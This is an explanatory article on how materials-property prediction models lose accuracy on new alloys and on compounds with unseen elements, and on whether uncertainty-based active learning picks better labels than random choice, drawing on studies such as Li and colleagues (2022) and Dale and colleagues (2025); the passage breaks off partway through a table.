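Materials scientists can test without lab work whether labelling selected materials makes a model more accurate. They train a model on an old version of a database, treat the materials added later as an unlabelled pool, and reveal labels only for those an acquisition rule selects.

The Materials Project is a public database of crystals with properties calculated by DFT, the quantum-mechanical method that also supplied the labels for the atomic simulations. One property is the formation energy, the energy of a compound minus the energy of its pure elements, per atom. If it is positive, the separate elements are more stable than the compound. Researchers looking for new materials use predicted formation energies to choose which candidates to run a full calculation on.

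In *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction*, Li, DeCost and colleagues (2022) took models trained on the database's June 2018 version, which had 69,239 materials, and tested them on alloys added by November 2021. They included only alloys made entirely from a set of 34 metallic elements between lithium and barium. The 2021 version contained 7,800 of these, of which 2,261 were already in the 2018 version and 5,539 were new.

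### A thirteenfold increase in error

The main model was ALIGNN, a graph neural network that represents a crystal as a network of atoms joined by bonds. It also passes information between neighbouring bonds, which lets it account for the angles between them. At the time, it ranked first for predicting formation energy on Matbench, a standard set of tests for materials models. Its developers had trained it on 60,000 of the 2018 materials and tested it on 4,239 others, chosen at random.

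Li and colleagues compared it with three simpler models that use 90 numerical features of each crystal's composition and structure. The first was a random forest. The second, gradient-boosted trees, adds decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The third, a linear forest, fits a linear model and then fits a random forest to the remaining errors. The table gives the MAE in electronvolts (eV) per atom.

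| Model | 2018 test set | New alloys | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGNN | 0.022 | 0.297 | 13.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.075 | 0.239 | 3.2 |
| Random forest | 0.088 | 0.382 | 4.3 |
| Linear forest | 0.108 | 0.327 | 3.0 |

On the 2018 test set, ALIGNN's error was less than a third of the next best model's, but gradient-boosted trees did better than ALIGNN on the new alloys. Always predicting the average value of the new alloys would have given a smaller squared error on them than the random forest did.

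ALIGNN was still fairly accurate for new alloys with formation energies below 0.5 eV per atom. Above that, it underestimated many formation energies by 0.5 to 3.5 eV per atom. Some predictions were negative, which made very unstable alloys look stable. The range of the training labels doesn't fully explain these errors, because the underestimates began at 0.5 eV per atom, while the training data included alloys with formation energies up to 1.575 eV per atom and other materials up to 4.389.

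### How UMAP draws a map

To find out what the badly predicted alloys had in common, Li and colleagues used UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection), an algorithm that McInnes and colleagues published in 2018. It turns points with many features into dots on a plane and tries to keep similar points together. Unlike a self-organizing map, it has no fixed grid of cells. It works roughly as follows:

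1. Find each point's $k$ nearest neighbours, using all the features.
2. Give each neighbour a weight between 0 and 1 that falls with distance.
3. Combine the two weights of each pair, since $i$ may be a close neighbour of $j$ but not the other way round.
4. Place the dots on a plane and move them repeatedly, pulling pairs with high weights together and pushing other pairs apart.

The weight in step 2 is

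$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{d_{ij}-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right),$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from point $i$ to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ neighbours add up to $\log_2 k$. Step 3 replaces the two weights with $w_{ij}+w_{ji}-w_{ij}w_{ji}$.

For example, if a point's three nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 3, their weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. If the distances are 10, 20 and 30, the weights are the same. The width of the empty space between two clusters on the map is therefore a poor measure of how different they are. If a cluster contains no training data, its members mostly have each other as nearest neighbours, but the map doesn't show how far they are from the training data.

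A small number of neighbours, $k$, tends to give many small clusters, while a large one shows the broad structure. *Discovery of sustainable energy materials via the machine-learned material space* (2025), which maps materials with a network trained on their optical spectra, reports that reasonable changes to the settings altered how the maps looked but not the conclusions. UMAP also uses random numbers, and even with a fixed seed the maps could differ slightly between operating systems.

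Li and colleagues mapped the old and new alloys together, using the 90 features but not the formation energies. The accurately predicted new alloys shared clusters with training alloys, while most of the badly predicted ones formed a separate cluster. Principal component analysis, a simpler method that only combines features linearly, showed no clear clusters.

The alloys in the separate cluster had strongly distorted crystal lattices, and their atoms had few nearest neighbours. The training alloys covered only the lowest third of the full range of the distortion feature, so checking each feature's range would have given a warning without a map. But a range check can't detect new combinations of familiar values, such as the estate agent's large house in the city.

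### Rare materials with accurate predictions

Simpler measures of coverage were much less reliable. Every crystal belongs to one of 230 space groups, according to its symmetry. Three space groups had few training alloys and many new ones, but ALIGNN's results differed widely across the three.

| Space group | Training alloys | New alloys | ALIGNN's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 187 | 15 | 538 | Accurate |
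| 38 | 4 | 1,045 | Reasonably accurate, even far outside the energy range of the 4 training alloys |
| 71 | Few | Many more | Accurate at low energies, much too low above 0.5 eV |

Prioritising space groups by their ratio of new alloys to training alloys would give high priority to group 38, where the ratio is 261 to 1. The model's predictions for most of the new alloys in that group were already good, so labelling them would mostly have confirmed those predictions.

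Counting the training alloys that contained each element didn't help predict ALIGNN's errors either. Across the 34 elements, Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.06 between this count and the error on new alloys containing the element. Potassium, rubidium and caesium, for example, were rare in the training alloys, but the errors for new alloys containing them were small.

One reason may be that ALIGNN had also learned about these elements from other materials. Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between the error for an element and the number of training materials containing it, alloys or not, so elements with more examples tended to have smaller errors. Above about 1,000 examples, this relationship disappeared. Two simpler models, gradient-boosted trees and the linear forest, also benefited from other materials. When trained only on alloys, they lost their advantage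 over the random forest on the new alloys.

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues suggests that this isn't limited to alloys. Each of its 264 tests excludes a whole class of materials, such as nitrides or cubic crystals, from the training data. In 111 of them, the network's average error on the excluded class was no larger than on familiar materials. Some of these classes may have had labels that were easier to predict. In the other 153 tests, detectors based on distance or density tended to recognise the excluded class better when the network's error had increased more. The detectors may therefore be more useful than their near-chance average performance suggests, but measuring the increase in error requires labels.

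In some cases, sparse coverage has also coincided with larger errors. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) presents potentials based on the successor to the network that Li and colleagues tested. These potentials became less accurate when the test included five more elements that were under-represented in their training data, while the accuracy of other developers' potentials hardly changed.

In *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning*, Sugiura and Mizoguchi (2026) found examples of both kinds in layered crystals. Their model had unusually large errors for crystals with layers of yttrium and oxygen, which they attribute to the small number of training examples containing yttrium. It also had large errors for crystals based on graphite, which they explain by the rarity of graphite's bonding in the training data, although carbon was common there. Counting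 the elements in the training data would have revealed the shortage of yttrium but not the shortage of graphite's bonding.

### Fifty labels from the right place

Li and colleagues then added some of the new alloys to the training data and retrained the random forest, comparing several ways of choosing which alloys to add.

| 50 new alloys chosen by | MAE on the new alloys (eV per atom) |
|---|---|
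| No new alloys | 0.382 |
| Random choice from all 5,539 | 0.27 |
| Random choice from the separate UMAP cluster | 0.13 |
| Committee disagreement | Slightly lower than with UMAP |

Choosing at random from the whole pool took about 250 labels to reach 0.13. The committee consisted of the three simpler models. Combining their disagreement with the UMAP cluster brought no further improvement.

To see whether a better rule was possible, Li and colleagues also selected the alloys with the largest true errors, which a real project couldn't know before labeling. The committee did almost as well, so Li and colleagues concluded that its selection was close to the best possible. But the 50 alloys with the largest errors may be nearly identical to one another, so a more varied selection might have done better than either method.

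Why did so few labels help so much? Figures from Sugiura and Mizoguchi, who repeated the test with other models, suggest an answer. An older graph network, CGCNN, had an RMS error of 0.876 eV per atom on the new alloys. Among those with formation energies up to 1.575 eV, the highest in the training alloys, it was 0.332. Above that it was 2.778. If $p$ is the share of new alloys above 1.575 eV, then

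$$0.876^2 = (1-p)\times 0.332^2 + p\times 2.778^2,$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.086. So less than 9 percent of the new alloys caused about 87 percent of the squared error. Of 50 alloys chosen at random, only about 4 would come from this group. A rule that finds most of the group can therefore beat random choice easily. The advantage would be smaller if the errors were spread evenly over the pool.

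The random forest's own uncertainty was less useful. Li and colleagues measured it as the width of the range containing the middle 95 percent of the trees' predictions. This width correlated only moderately with the prediction error. Based on the training alloys, a sensible threshold would have been between 1.5 and 2 eV per atom. But many alloys above that threshold had accurate predictions, and some with poor predictions had uncertainties of only 1 to 1.5 eV per atom.

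The random forest's trees cannot continue a trend beyond the training data, but the linear forest can, so their predictions are likely to differ on unfamiliar alloys. ALIGNN's predictions also differed from those of the simpler models on such alloys. Li and colleagues grouped the new alloys by how much ALIGNN's predictions differed from those of the other three models and found two clusters. The average difference between ALIGNN and gradient-boosted trees was 0.69 eV in one cluster and 0.07 eV in the other.

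### A stand-in model and a known answer

The improvement from 0.382 to 0.13 is for the random forest, because Li and colleagues did not retrain ALIGNN on the selected alloys. Training ALIGNN had taken 28 hours on GPUs and 224 hours on CPUs, compared with about a minute for a simpler model. They used the random forest as a stand-in because its predictions for the new alloys had the highest correlation with ALIGNN's (0.83).

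This correlation suggests that both models make similar errors, but not that they would learn equally fast from the same labels. A decision tree can create a separate branch for a few unusual alloys, but in a neural network, 50 new examples among 60,000 old ones might have little effect unless developers give them extra weight. Li, Persaud and colleagues (2023) later found, in *On the redundancy in large material datasets*, that training materials selected with one type of model usually worked well for others too. So the selected alloys would probably help ALIGNN, but how much is unknown.

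The average error fell by 0.25 eV per atom, more than overlap between the training and test data can explain. Some of the 5,539 test alloys may have been in the training data, because the pool was also the test set. But even if each of the 50 selected alloys originally had an error of 4 eV per atom, predicting all of them perfectly would lower the average by less than 0.04.

More importantly, the remaining test alloys include close relatives of the selected ones. Testing on them is right for someone screening a fixed list of candidates, since the labels are meant to help with the rest of that list. But it doesn't measure how accurate the model would be on alloys from the next database update, which may form new clusters.

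Another weakness of the UMAP result is that Li and colleagues had already seen the errors when they decided which cluster to sample, even though the algorithm didn't use them. When UMAP was set to use fewer neighbours, the map split into smaller and more scattered clusters, and a user without labels would have had to choose among them. Space groups 38 and 187 show that a poorly covered group can easily be harmless. The MAE of 0.13 therefore shows what UMAP-guided sampling can achieve if the user picks the right cluster. A fairer test would fix the map's settings and a rule for choosing clusters before anyone sees the errors.

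Committee disagreement avoids this problem by ranking the alloys automatically. It also gave the lower error, so it is the better supported of the two methods.

### Updates since 2021

Models also lost accuracy on materials other than alloys and in other databases. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained models on older versions of the Materials Project and two similar databases, JARVIS and OQMD, and tested them on materials added later. The RMS error on the newer materials was often more than three times as large as on a random test set from the old version. When ALIGNN predicted formation energies in the Materials Project, it was 7.4 times as large.

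More data from the 2018 version wouldn't have solved the problem. Training on a small selection from the 2021 version gave much better predictions for 2021 materials than training on ten times as many materials from 2018, and did about equally well on the 2018 test set.

Changing the model can also help. Sugiura and Mizoguchi took three graph networks already trained on millions of simulations of molecules on surfaces and, without training them further, used their features as inputs to a simple regression model, which they trained on the 2018 alloys. Without any labels from the new alloys, its MAE on them was 0.143, nearly as low as the random forest's with 50 selected labels. On alloys above 1.575 eV, its RMS error was 0.881, compared with 2.778 for CGCNN trained in the usual way. That is still almost six times its error on the other alloys, so adding selected labels might reduce it further,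 but they didn't test this.

Current models are trained on far more data. Hart and Pursley (2026), in *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?*, tested fourteen pretrained potentials on 1.45 million structures, mostly alloys, from AFLOW, a database not used to train any of them. Average errors ranged from 0.018 to 0.127 eV per atom. Eight of the potentials were trained mainly on OMat24, a collection of 118 million structures. Their errors were 0.016 to 0.029 eV per atom on AFLOW structures that were also in their training data, and only 0.005 to 0.012 higher on new ones. The error of CHGNet, which was trained only on Materials Project data, was 0.078 higher on new structures.

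This loss is much smaller than ALIGNN's in 2022, but the test was also easier in some ways. The averages exclude structures with errors above 1 eV per atom, which would have removed ALIGNN's worst failures. Most of the new structures also had the same composition as a training example, but with the atoms arranged differently. The old weakness remains, as the typical error of every potential rises by a factor of 1.6 to 3.3 from the most stable structures to the least stable.

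Database updates can change labels as well as add materials. In May 2021, an update to the Materials Project changed the formation energies of many compounds by applying a new correction scheme, without any new data (Materials Project release log, 2021). This is concept shift, which scores based only on inputs can't detect. It probably had little effect on the 2022 test, since Hart and Pursley note that the database's corrections don't apply to compounds made only of metals. It may affect comparisons that include oxides more.

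The Materials Project's *database versions* page lists 74,052 additional materials in the June 2026 release, from a large collection of predicted crystals called GNoME. Their labels were computed with r2SCAN, a version of DFT, so anyone testing an older model on them should first check that the model's training labels came from the same method.

Forecasts for new materials can be systematically wrong even when the labelling method stays the same. In *CrystalJev*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated 8,000 candidate crystals by replacing elements in known ones, and registered their forecasts before calculating labels for 2,100 of the candidates. In the random samples, 5.7 percent of the candidates were stable. Forecasts of this share based on eight pretrained potentials were 0.9 to 2.2 percentage points too high. Recalculating known crystals with the same procedure indicated that the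 candidates differed from known crystals and that the labelling method had not changed.

Corrections that used only the inputs removed part of this bias or overshot. Adjusting the forecasts with 595 randomly chosen labels reduced the error to less than 1 percentage point for all eight potentials. Labels chosen by active learning are a poor substitute here. Kang and colleagues simulated loops that adjusted their forecasts using only the labels the loops had selected, and the forecasts missed more than three quarters of the stable crystals left in the pool. A project that uses 50 labels on an isolated cluster therefore also needs some random ones to measure how well the model works on the rest.

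## Compounds containing an element the model never saw

The alloys added in 2021 contained only elements already in the models' training data. A leave-one-element-out test is harsher. Researchers remove every compound that contains a given element, such as fluorine, train a model on the rest, and then test it on the compounds they removed. A list of the elements in the training data is enough to find this gap, but deciding which fluorine compounds to label first is harder.

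In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on data without fluorine compounds or without iron compounds. They used the removed compounds as the pool to label from, starting with those whose predictions were most uncertain. When their main model predicted the formation energies of fluorine compounds, choosing by uncertainty was no better than choosing at random until they had labelled about a fifth of the pool.

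### Most missing elements cause little trouble

A new element sounds like a serious gap, but it often isn't one. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, left out one element at a time from the Materials Project and predicted the formation energies of its compounds. They measured accuracy with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

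where $y_i$ is a label, $\hat y_i$ the prediction and $\bar y$ the average label. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does worse than always predicting the average scores below 0. ALIGNN, the graph network from the alloy test, scored above 0.95 for 85 percent of the elements. Gradient-boosted trees did so for 68 percent.

This works because most models receive a description of each element, such as its electronegativity and its place in the periodic table, so they can treat an unseen element like a similar one in the training data. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, also tested one-hot encoding, which gives each of 94 elements its own on/off input. The input for a missing element is never on during training, so the network can't learn how to use it. For five of the six elements they tested, one-hot encoding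 gave larger errors than giving the network no information about the elements. Without oxygen in the training data, for example, the MAE was 2.83 eV per atom with one-hot encoding and 0.92 with no element information.

Hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine remain difficult even with a good description. In 2024, Li and colleagues found no simple reason for this. The amount of training data hardly mattered, and high electronegativity isn't necessarily a problem, since ALIGNN scored above 0.96 for chlorine. When the researchers trained a second model to correct the errors, it relied mainly on chemical composition and much less on crystal structure.

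They also used UMAP to map the features that ALIGNN had learned, and measured how dense the training data was around each test compound. Of the magnesium compounds, 76 percent lay in well-covered regions, although the training data contained no magnesium. Of the oxygen compounds, 87 percent lay outside these regions, but $R^2$ was above 0.9 for the other 13 percent. Similarity to the training compounds was thus a better guide to accuracy than whether the training data contained the element.

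Adding more training data that lacks the missing element doesn't fill this kind of gap. In a larger database, the error on hydrogen compounds increased fivefold when the training set without hydrogen grew from about 10,000 materials to a million. The model overestimated the compounds' formation energies even more.

### Fluorine and iron

Dale and colleagues chose fluorine as a difficult element and iron as an easy one for comparison. They used the JARVIS database and predicted formation energy and band gap. The band gap is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a material, and it is zero in metals. The table gives ALIGNN's errors on familiar test compounds and, in the last column, on compounds containing the missing element. Errors are in eV per atom for formation energy and in eV for band gap.

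| Property | Missing element | MAE, familiar compounds | MAE, missing element | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formation energy | Fluorine | 0.036 | 1.091 | −0.64 |
| Formation energy | Iron | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.99 |
| Band gap | Fluorine | 0.137 | 1.244 | −7.07 |
| Band gap | Iron | 0.155 | 0.171 | 0.03 |

For formation energy, the error increased thirtyfold when fluorine was left out of the training data, but by less than a factor of two when iron was. A rule that flags every compound with an unseen element would give both elements the same priority, and most of the money spent on labeling iron compounds would do little to reduce the error.

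The model did worse in the last row than the MAE alone suggests. An $R^2$ of 0.03 means that its squared error was almost as large as if it had always predicted the average. Many iron compounds probably have a band gap of zero. Predicting those correctly keeps the MAE low, while a few large errors can dominate the squared error.

### What calibration can and cannot change

Dale and colleagues ranked the compounds by uncertainty, an estimate of how large each prediction's error is likely to be. They obtained it from ALIGNN in two ways. In the first, they trained a committee of five networks from different random starting points and used the standard deviation of the networks' predictions as the uncertainty.

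The second needed only one trained network. They shifted its weights in two directions, kept the versions whose training loss stayed below 0.1, and used these to define a normal distribution for each weight. They then drew many new networks from these distributions and took the standard deviation of the networks' predictions.

A model's uncertainties are calibrated if its errors are as large as they imply. Suppose a model gives an uncertainty of 0.1 for each of 100 predictions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 68 predictions should be within 0.1 of the true value and about 95 within 0.2. If only 40 are within 0.1, the model is overconfident. Calibration corrects this by adjusting the uncertainties after training, without changing the predictions.

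The first of their two calibration methods is a linear adjustment,

$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = a\,\sigma + b,$$

which chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \left[\ln \sigma_{\text{new},i}^2 + \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma_{\text{new},i}^2}\right],$$

where $r_i$ is the error of prediction $i$. The first term penalises large uncertainties, and the second penalises small uncertainties on predictions with large errors. For a single prediction, the sum is smallest when the uncertainty equals the size of the error. The second method is a small neural network that takes a prediction and its uncertainty and returns a new uncertainty. Its training makes the share of errors within each range match the share that the uncertainties imply.

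The linear method keeps the uncertainties in the same order, so it doesn't affect which compounds get labelled unless the multiplier $a$ is zero or negative. For example, multiplying uncertainties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 by 3 gives 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, and the third compound still comes first. Adding a constant doesn't change the order either. The neural network can change the order because it also uses the prediction. It might turn the same three uncertainties into 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, which puts the second compound first.

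Multiplying the uncertainties does matter if the rule is a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, none of the three original uncertainties qualifies, but two of the tripled ones do. *Uncertainty Calibration in Molecular Machine Learning* (Garain, Pinheiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on shapes of the molecule acrolein, calibrated selection reached similar accuracy with 4,546 fewer training points than uncalibrated selection. The saving probably came from a change in how many points qualified for labelling, because the paper's calibration method, isotonic regression, can create ties but never reverses the order of two uncertainties.

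The supplement to *Predicting materials properties without crystal structure* (2019) argues that active learning is robust to badly scaled uncertainties, because users already have to tune how much weight the acquisition rule gives to uncertainty, which has much the same effect as rescaling it. This is right about scale, but rescaling doesn't correct uncertainties that rank candidates in the wrong order. So Yin, Panapitiya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating uncertainty-based active learning for accelerating the generalization of molecular property prediction*, measured calibration separately from ranking, which they assessed by the rank correlation between uncertainty and error. They consider ranking more relevant for choosing what to label. In their tests, the scores that best recognised unfamiliar molecules were distances to the three nearest training molecules, which aren't calibrated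 to error.

### Why the correction doesn't carry over

Dale and colleagues fitted both calibration methods to errors on familiar compounds and then applied them to the unfamiliar fluorine compounds. They had to do this because measuring errors on the fluorine compounds requires labels, and they were still choosing which compounds to label.

The trouble is that a committee's spread captures only part of its error. For $M$ models with predictions $f_m$, average $\bar f$ and true value $y$,

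$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-y)^2 = (\bar f-y)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2.$$

The last term is the spread, which can be computed without a label. The term before it is the error that the models share. Calibration in effect estimates how large the total error usually is for a given spread, and this relationship may differ for unfamiliar compounds.

Suppose three models predict −1.9, −2.0 and −2.1 eV per atom for a fluorine compound whose true formation energy is −3.1. The standard deviation of the predictions is 0.08, but their average is off by 1.1. If errors on familiar compounds are typically twice the standard deviation, calibration raises the uncertainty to 0.16, which is still far too low. Such shared errors are likely with fluorine, because every type of model that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 overestimated the formation energies of fluorine compounds.

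Dale and colleagues found that in the fluorine test for formation energy, the neural network almost eliminated miscalibration on familiar compounds, but the linear method worked slightly better on the fluorine compounds. For band gaps, the linear method failed on familiar data, where the errors didn't follow a normal distribution, but improved the uncertainties on unfamiliar data. In other cases, calibration improved the uncertainties on familiar compounds and worsened them on unfamiliar ones. Good results on familiar data were therefore a poor predictor of results on the pool.

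In the fluorine test for formation energy, the single network's uncalibrated uncertainties matched the actual errors better than those from the committee of five. The committee was still generally better at choosing which compounds to label.

### The selection experiment

Dale and colleagues set aside a fifth of the unfamiliar compounds as a test set, 217 for fluorine and 163 for iron. The remaining 870 or so fluorine and 653 iron compounds formed the two pools. The team added between 5 percent (43 compounds for fluorine) and 100 percent of a pool to the original training data, most uncertain compounds first, and retrained the model. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and compared the results with a random baseline. The table shows the results for both kinds of uncertainty with ALIGNN.

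| Property and missing element | Committee of five | Single network with shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Formation energy, fluorine | No better than random until 20% of the pool | No better than random until about 50% |
| Formation energy, iron | Slightly better than random, unless calibrated by the neural network | Equal to random or worse |
| Band gap, fluorine | Never better than random | Never better than random |
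| Band gap, iron | Better than random on average | Better on average with linear calibration |

For formation energy, the error on fluorine compounds fell from about 0.3 to 0.06 eV per atom as the training set grew. The error on iron compounds fell only from 0.06 to 0.03, so no rule could gain much. Calibration rarely helped. The single network in the last row beat random choice only with linear calibration, but this difference is probably due to chance, because both versions would have selected the same compounds unless the fitted factor was zero or negative.

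They repeated the experiment with a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, using the disagreement between their predictions as the uncertainty. For formation energy, choosing samples at random worked as well as choosing the most uncertain ones, or better, for both elements. For the band gaps of iron compounds, choosing the most uncertain samples worked better once the training set included more than 20 percent of the pool.

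The error bars show one standard deviation across five runs, and they overlapped even where the uncertainty methods were ahead on iron. Two methods can still differ in performance when their bars overlap. If two bars of the same length just touch, the difference between the averages is about 3.2 times its standard error, and a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But where the bars overlap substantially, small advantages in either direction could easily disappear with more runs. The evidence supports the claim that uncertainty gave no dependable benefit, but it is too weak to show that random choice is better.

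### Finding a gap and choosing within it

Committee disagreement worked very well on the new alloys but helped little in the fluorine test, probably because the pools were made up differently. The alloy pool mixed well-covered materials with a poorly covered cluster, so a score could be effective just by separating the two. The fluorine pool contained only fluorine compounds, which left the harder task of picking the most useful compounds inside the gap.

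Neither paper tests this explanation directly, but the alloy results of Li and colleagues fit it well. Choosing at random within the isolated cluster worked almost as well as choosing with the committee, so nearly all the benefit came from finding the cluster. Choosing at random from the fluorine pool is equivalent to choosing at random from that cluster, so it's a much stronger baseline than choosing at random from the whole alloy pool.

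By a rough calculation, a detector could help much more with the alloy pool than with the fluorine pool. About 4 of 50 random labels from the alloy pool would go to the alloys that account for most of the squared error, while a perfect detector could direct all 50 to them, roughly 12 times as many. If the fluorine pool resembled the oxygen compounds in the 2024 study, 87 percent of it would lie outside the training data. About 37 of 43 random labels would then already fall in the gap, and a perfect detector could add only 6.

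Some of Dale and colleagues' results are harder to explain this way. The committee's errors on fluorine compounds seemed to form two separate peaks, so the model apparently predicted some compounds much better than others. A good score could have used that difference. The explanation therefore accounts for a small advantage over random choice, but not for a complete lack of one. Active-learning bias may have cancelled part of the benefit if the most uncertain compounds were unusual even among fluorine compounds. The iron pool probably mixed covered and uncovered compounds, as the magnesium compounds did, but it is also a weak test because the errors were so small to begin with that even good detection would have improved the model little.

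The committee also lacked the linear forest used in the alloy test, so its random forest and gradient-boosted trees may have agreed more often on wrong predictions. But the same pair had worked well on an ordinary mixed pool in 2023, when Li and colleagues used the models' disagreement to select formation-energy data from three databases, including the same version of JARVIS. Boosted trees trained on 30 to 35 percent of the pool, chosen this way, were as accurate as those trained on 70 to 90 percent chosen at random. Much of that pool consisted of over-represented materials that added little, and the test set was a random sample of familiar data, so the committee could do well simply by avoiding redundant materials.

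There is also evidence that a score can help somewhat on unfamiliar data. Yin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution evaluation of active learning pipelines for molecular property prediction*, predicted how strongly molecules interact with a solvent. They started with one collection of molecules and selected new ones from a more varied collection. Adding the 50 most uncertain molecules at a time eventually gave an RMS error about 0.05 kilocalories per mole lower than random choice, averaged over thirty runs. It also beat the final accuracy of random choice with 37 percent as many new molecules.

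They then restricted the starting data to molecules made only of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. The advantage was again about 0.05, and it took around seven rounds to appear. With a random starting set of the same size, the advantage was about 0.1 throughout. The uncertainties still helped when the starting data lacked whole elements, as in the fluorine test, but they were apparently less useful.

A direct test would be to mix the fluorine compounds into a large pool of familiar ones and run the same acquisition rule again. If the explanation is right, the rule should clearly beat random choice, because most randomly chosen labels would go to familiar compounds.

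### Ten random compounds

Random selection is also hard to improve on when a few labels remove most of the error. In separate tests, Zhao and Li removed compounds containing hydrogen, boron, oxygen, iodine, platinum or fluorine from the Materials Project, then added small random samples of them back to the training data. The fluorine test also removed chlorine and bromine, which makes it harder than the test by Dale and colleagues. Adding back two compounds cut the errors for hydrogen and fluorine by more than 75 percent. With ten, the error was below 0.2 eV per atom for all six elements. For hydrogen, oxygen and fluorine, ten compounds gave 85 to 95 percent of the improvement from 1,000.

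Retraining on the ten labeled compounds corrected more than a constant bias. Zhao and Li also used the ten labels to fit a linear correction to the original network's predictions, without retraining it. In the fluorine test, this correction reduced the error from 1.504 to 0.634, while retraining reduced it to 0.126. Adding the available crystals of the pure elements helped much less than adding compounds, though the number of crystals wasn't always ten.

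Recovery isn't always this fast. In Dale and colleagues' experiment, the error for fluorine was apparently still around 0.3 eV per atom with the first 43 compounds in the training data. The database and the training settings differed, and either could be responsible.

Zhao and Li chose all their compounds at random, so their results don't show whether choosing by a score could work even better. But the results suggest a way to start when a whole element is missing from the training data, which is to label about ten random compounds containing it and check the model's errors on them before retraining. The labelling could stop there if the errors were small, as they would be for an element like iron. Otherwise, as with fluorine, the model could be retrained on those compounds, and its uncertainties might then rank the remaining ones better than those of a model trained without the element.

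## Testing label selection against random choice

Random choice was hard to beat among the fluorine compounds, as it is in many other regression problems. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Active Learning for Scientific Computing in the Wild* (also titled *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?*), compared eleven selection methods with random choice on eight problems. Eight of the methods sometimes did worse than random choice. The other three never did, and all of them favoured inputs far from those already labelled.

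### Eight problems and eleven methods

| Problem | Inputs | Outputs | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave of varying frequency | 1 | 1 | Formula |
| Position of a robot arm's tip | 4 | 2 | Formula |
| Light reflected by five stacked layers | 5 | 201 | Simulator |
| Light reflected by an artificial material | 14 | 2,000 | Neural network that imitates a simulator |
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 5 | 1 | Random forest fitted to wind-tunnel data |
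| Water resistance of a yacht hull | 6 | 1 | Random forest fitted to towing tests |
| Bessel function | 2 | 1 | Solution of an equation |
| Damped oscillator | 3 | 100 | Solution of an equation |

Each run started with labels for 80 randomly chosen inputs and added 40 more in each of 50 rounds, for a total of 2,080. After every round, Ren and colleagues measured the mean squared error on 4,000 test inputs. They then divided the area under the resulting error curve by the area under the curve for random choice. A result of 0.9 means the average error over the run was 10 percent lower than with random choice, and a result above 1 means it was higher.

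| Method | What it favours | Ever worse than random? |
|---|---|---|
| Core-set | Inputs far from labelled inputs | No |
| Greedy sampling in $y$ | Predictions far from known labels | Yes |
| Improved greedy sampling | The product of these two distances | No |
| Committee | Disagreement among networks | Yes |
| Committee + diversity | Disagreement plus distance from labelled inputs | No |
| Committee + diversity + density | The same, plus similarity to neighbouring inputs | Yes |
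| Cluster-variance | Disagreement within clusters | Yes |
| BALD | Disagreement among copies of one network with random neurons switched off | Yes |
| Expected model output change | Labels likely to change the predictions most | Yes |
| Learning Loss | Large errors, as predicted by a second network | Yes |
| Density-aware core-set | Distance plus similarity to neighbouring inputs | Yes |

For the committee method, Ren and colleagues usually trained ten networks on all the labelled examples, each from different random starting weights. In each round they drew a new pool of random inputs and labelled the 40 on which the networks' predictions varied most. Core-set, the greedy rule from the first section, doesn't need predictions. It repeatedly picks the candidate farthest from every labelled or already chosen input until it has 40.

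### A setting that needs labels to tune

In most of these problems, the pool could be as large as the researchers liked, because they could invent new inputs at will. Ren and colleagues varied its size through the pool ratio,

$$\gamma = \frac{N_U}{k},$$

where $N_U$ is the number of candidates and $k$ is the number that get a label in each round. With $k = 40$, they tried ratios from 2 (80 candidates) to 64 (2,560 candidates). Earlier papers had used anything from 1 to 17,000.

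The best ratio differed between problems for every method. To find it for a new problem, a user would have to run the whole loop with several ratios and compare the errors. Testing six ratios with 2,000 new labels each could require 12,000 labels, while using the best ratio would save only a fraction of 2,000.

A user could also take the ratio that had worked best on earlier problems. Ren and colleagues tried this by giving each method the ratio that won most often across the eight problems. It usually gave a lower error than the average over all ratios, but many methods still lost to random choice. (They chose the ratio using results from the same eight problems, so a user with a new problem would probably do somewhat worse.)

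Core-set, improved greedy sampling and the committee with diversity did at least as well as random choice on every problem and at every ratio, and often much better. Some of the other methods had errors so large that Ren and colleagues cut off the bars in their chart. The plain committee usually helped, but it sometimes did worse than random choice on the sine wave.

*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark with a similar result. Random choice beat most methods in 89 percent of its experiments.

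### Near-duplicates in a batch

A larger pool contains more good candidates, but the best ones are more alike. Suppose a model has one input between 0 and 10 and labels at 0, 4 and 10, and its user adds two labels per round. For simplicity, let the committee's disagreement at a point equal the squared distance to the nearest label.

With a pool ratio of 2, there might be four candidates, at 2, 5, 7.2 and 9. The two with the most disagreement are 7.2 and 2, which lie in different gaps. With a pool ratio of 4, there might also be candidates at 1, 3, 6.9 and 7:

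| Candidate | Disagreement | Distance to nearest label | Distance after choosing 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9.00 | 3.0 | chosen |
| 6.9 | 8.41 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 7.2 | 7.84 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
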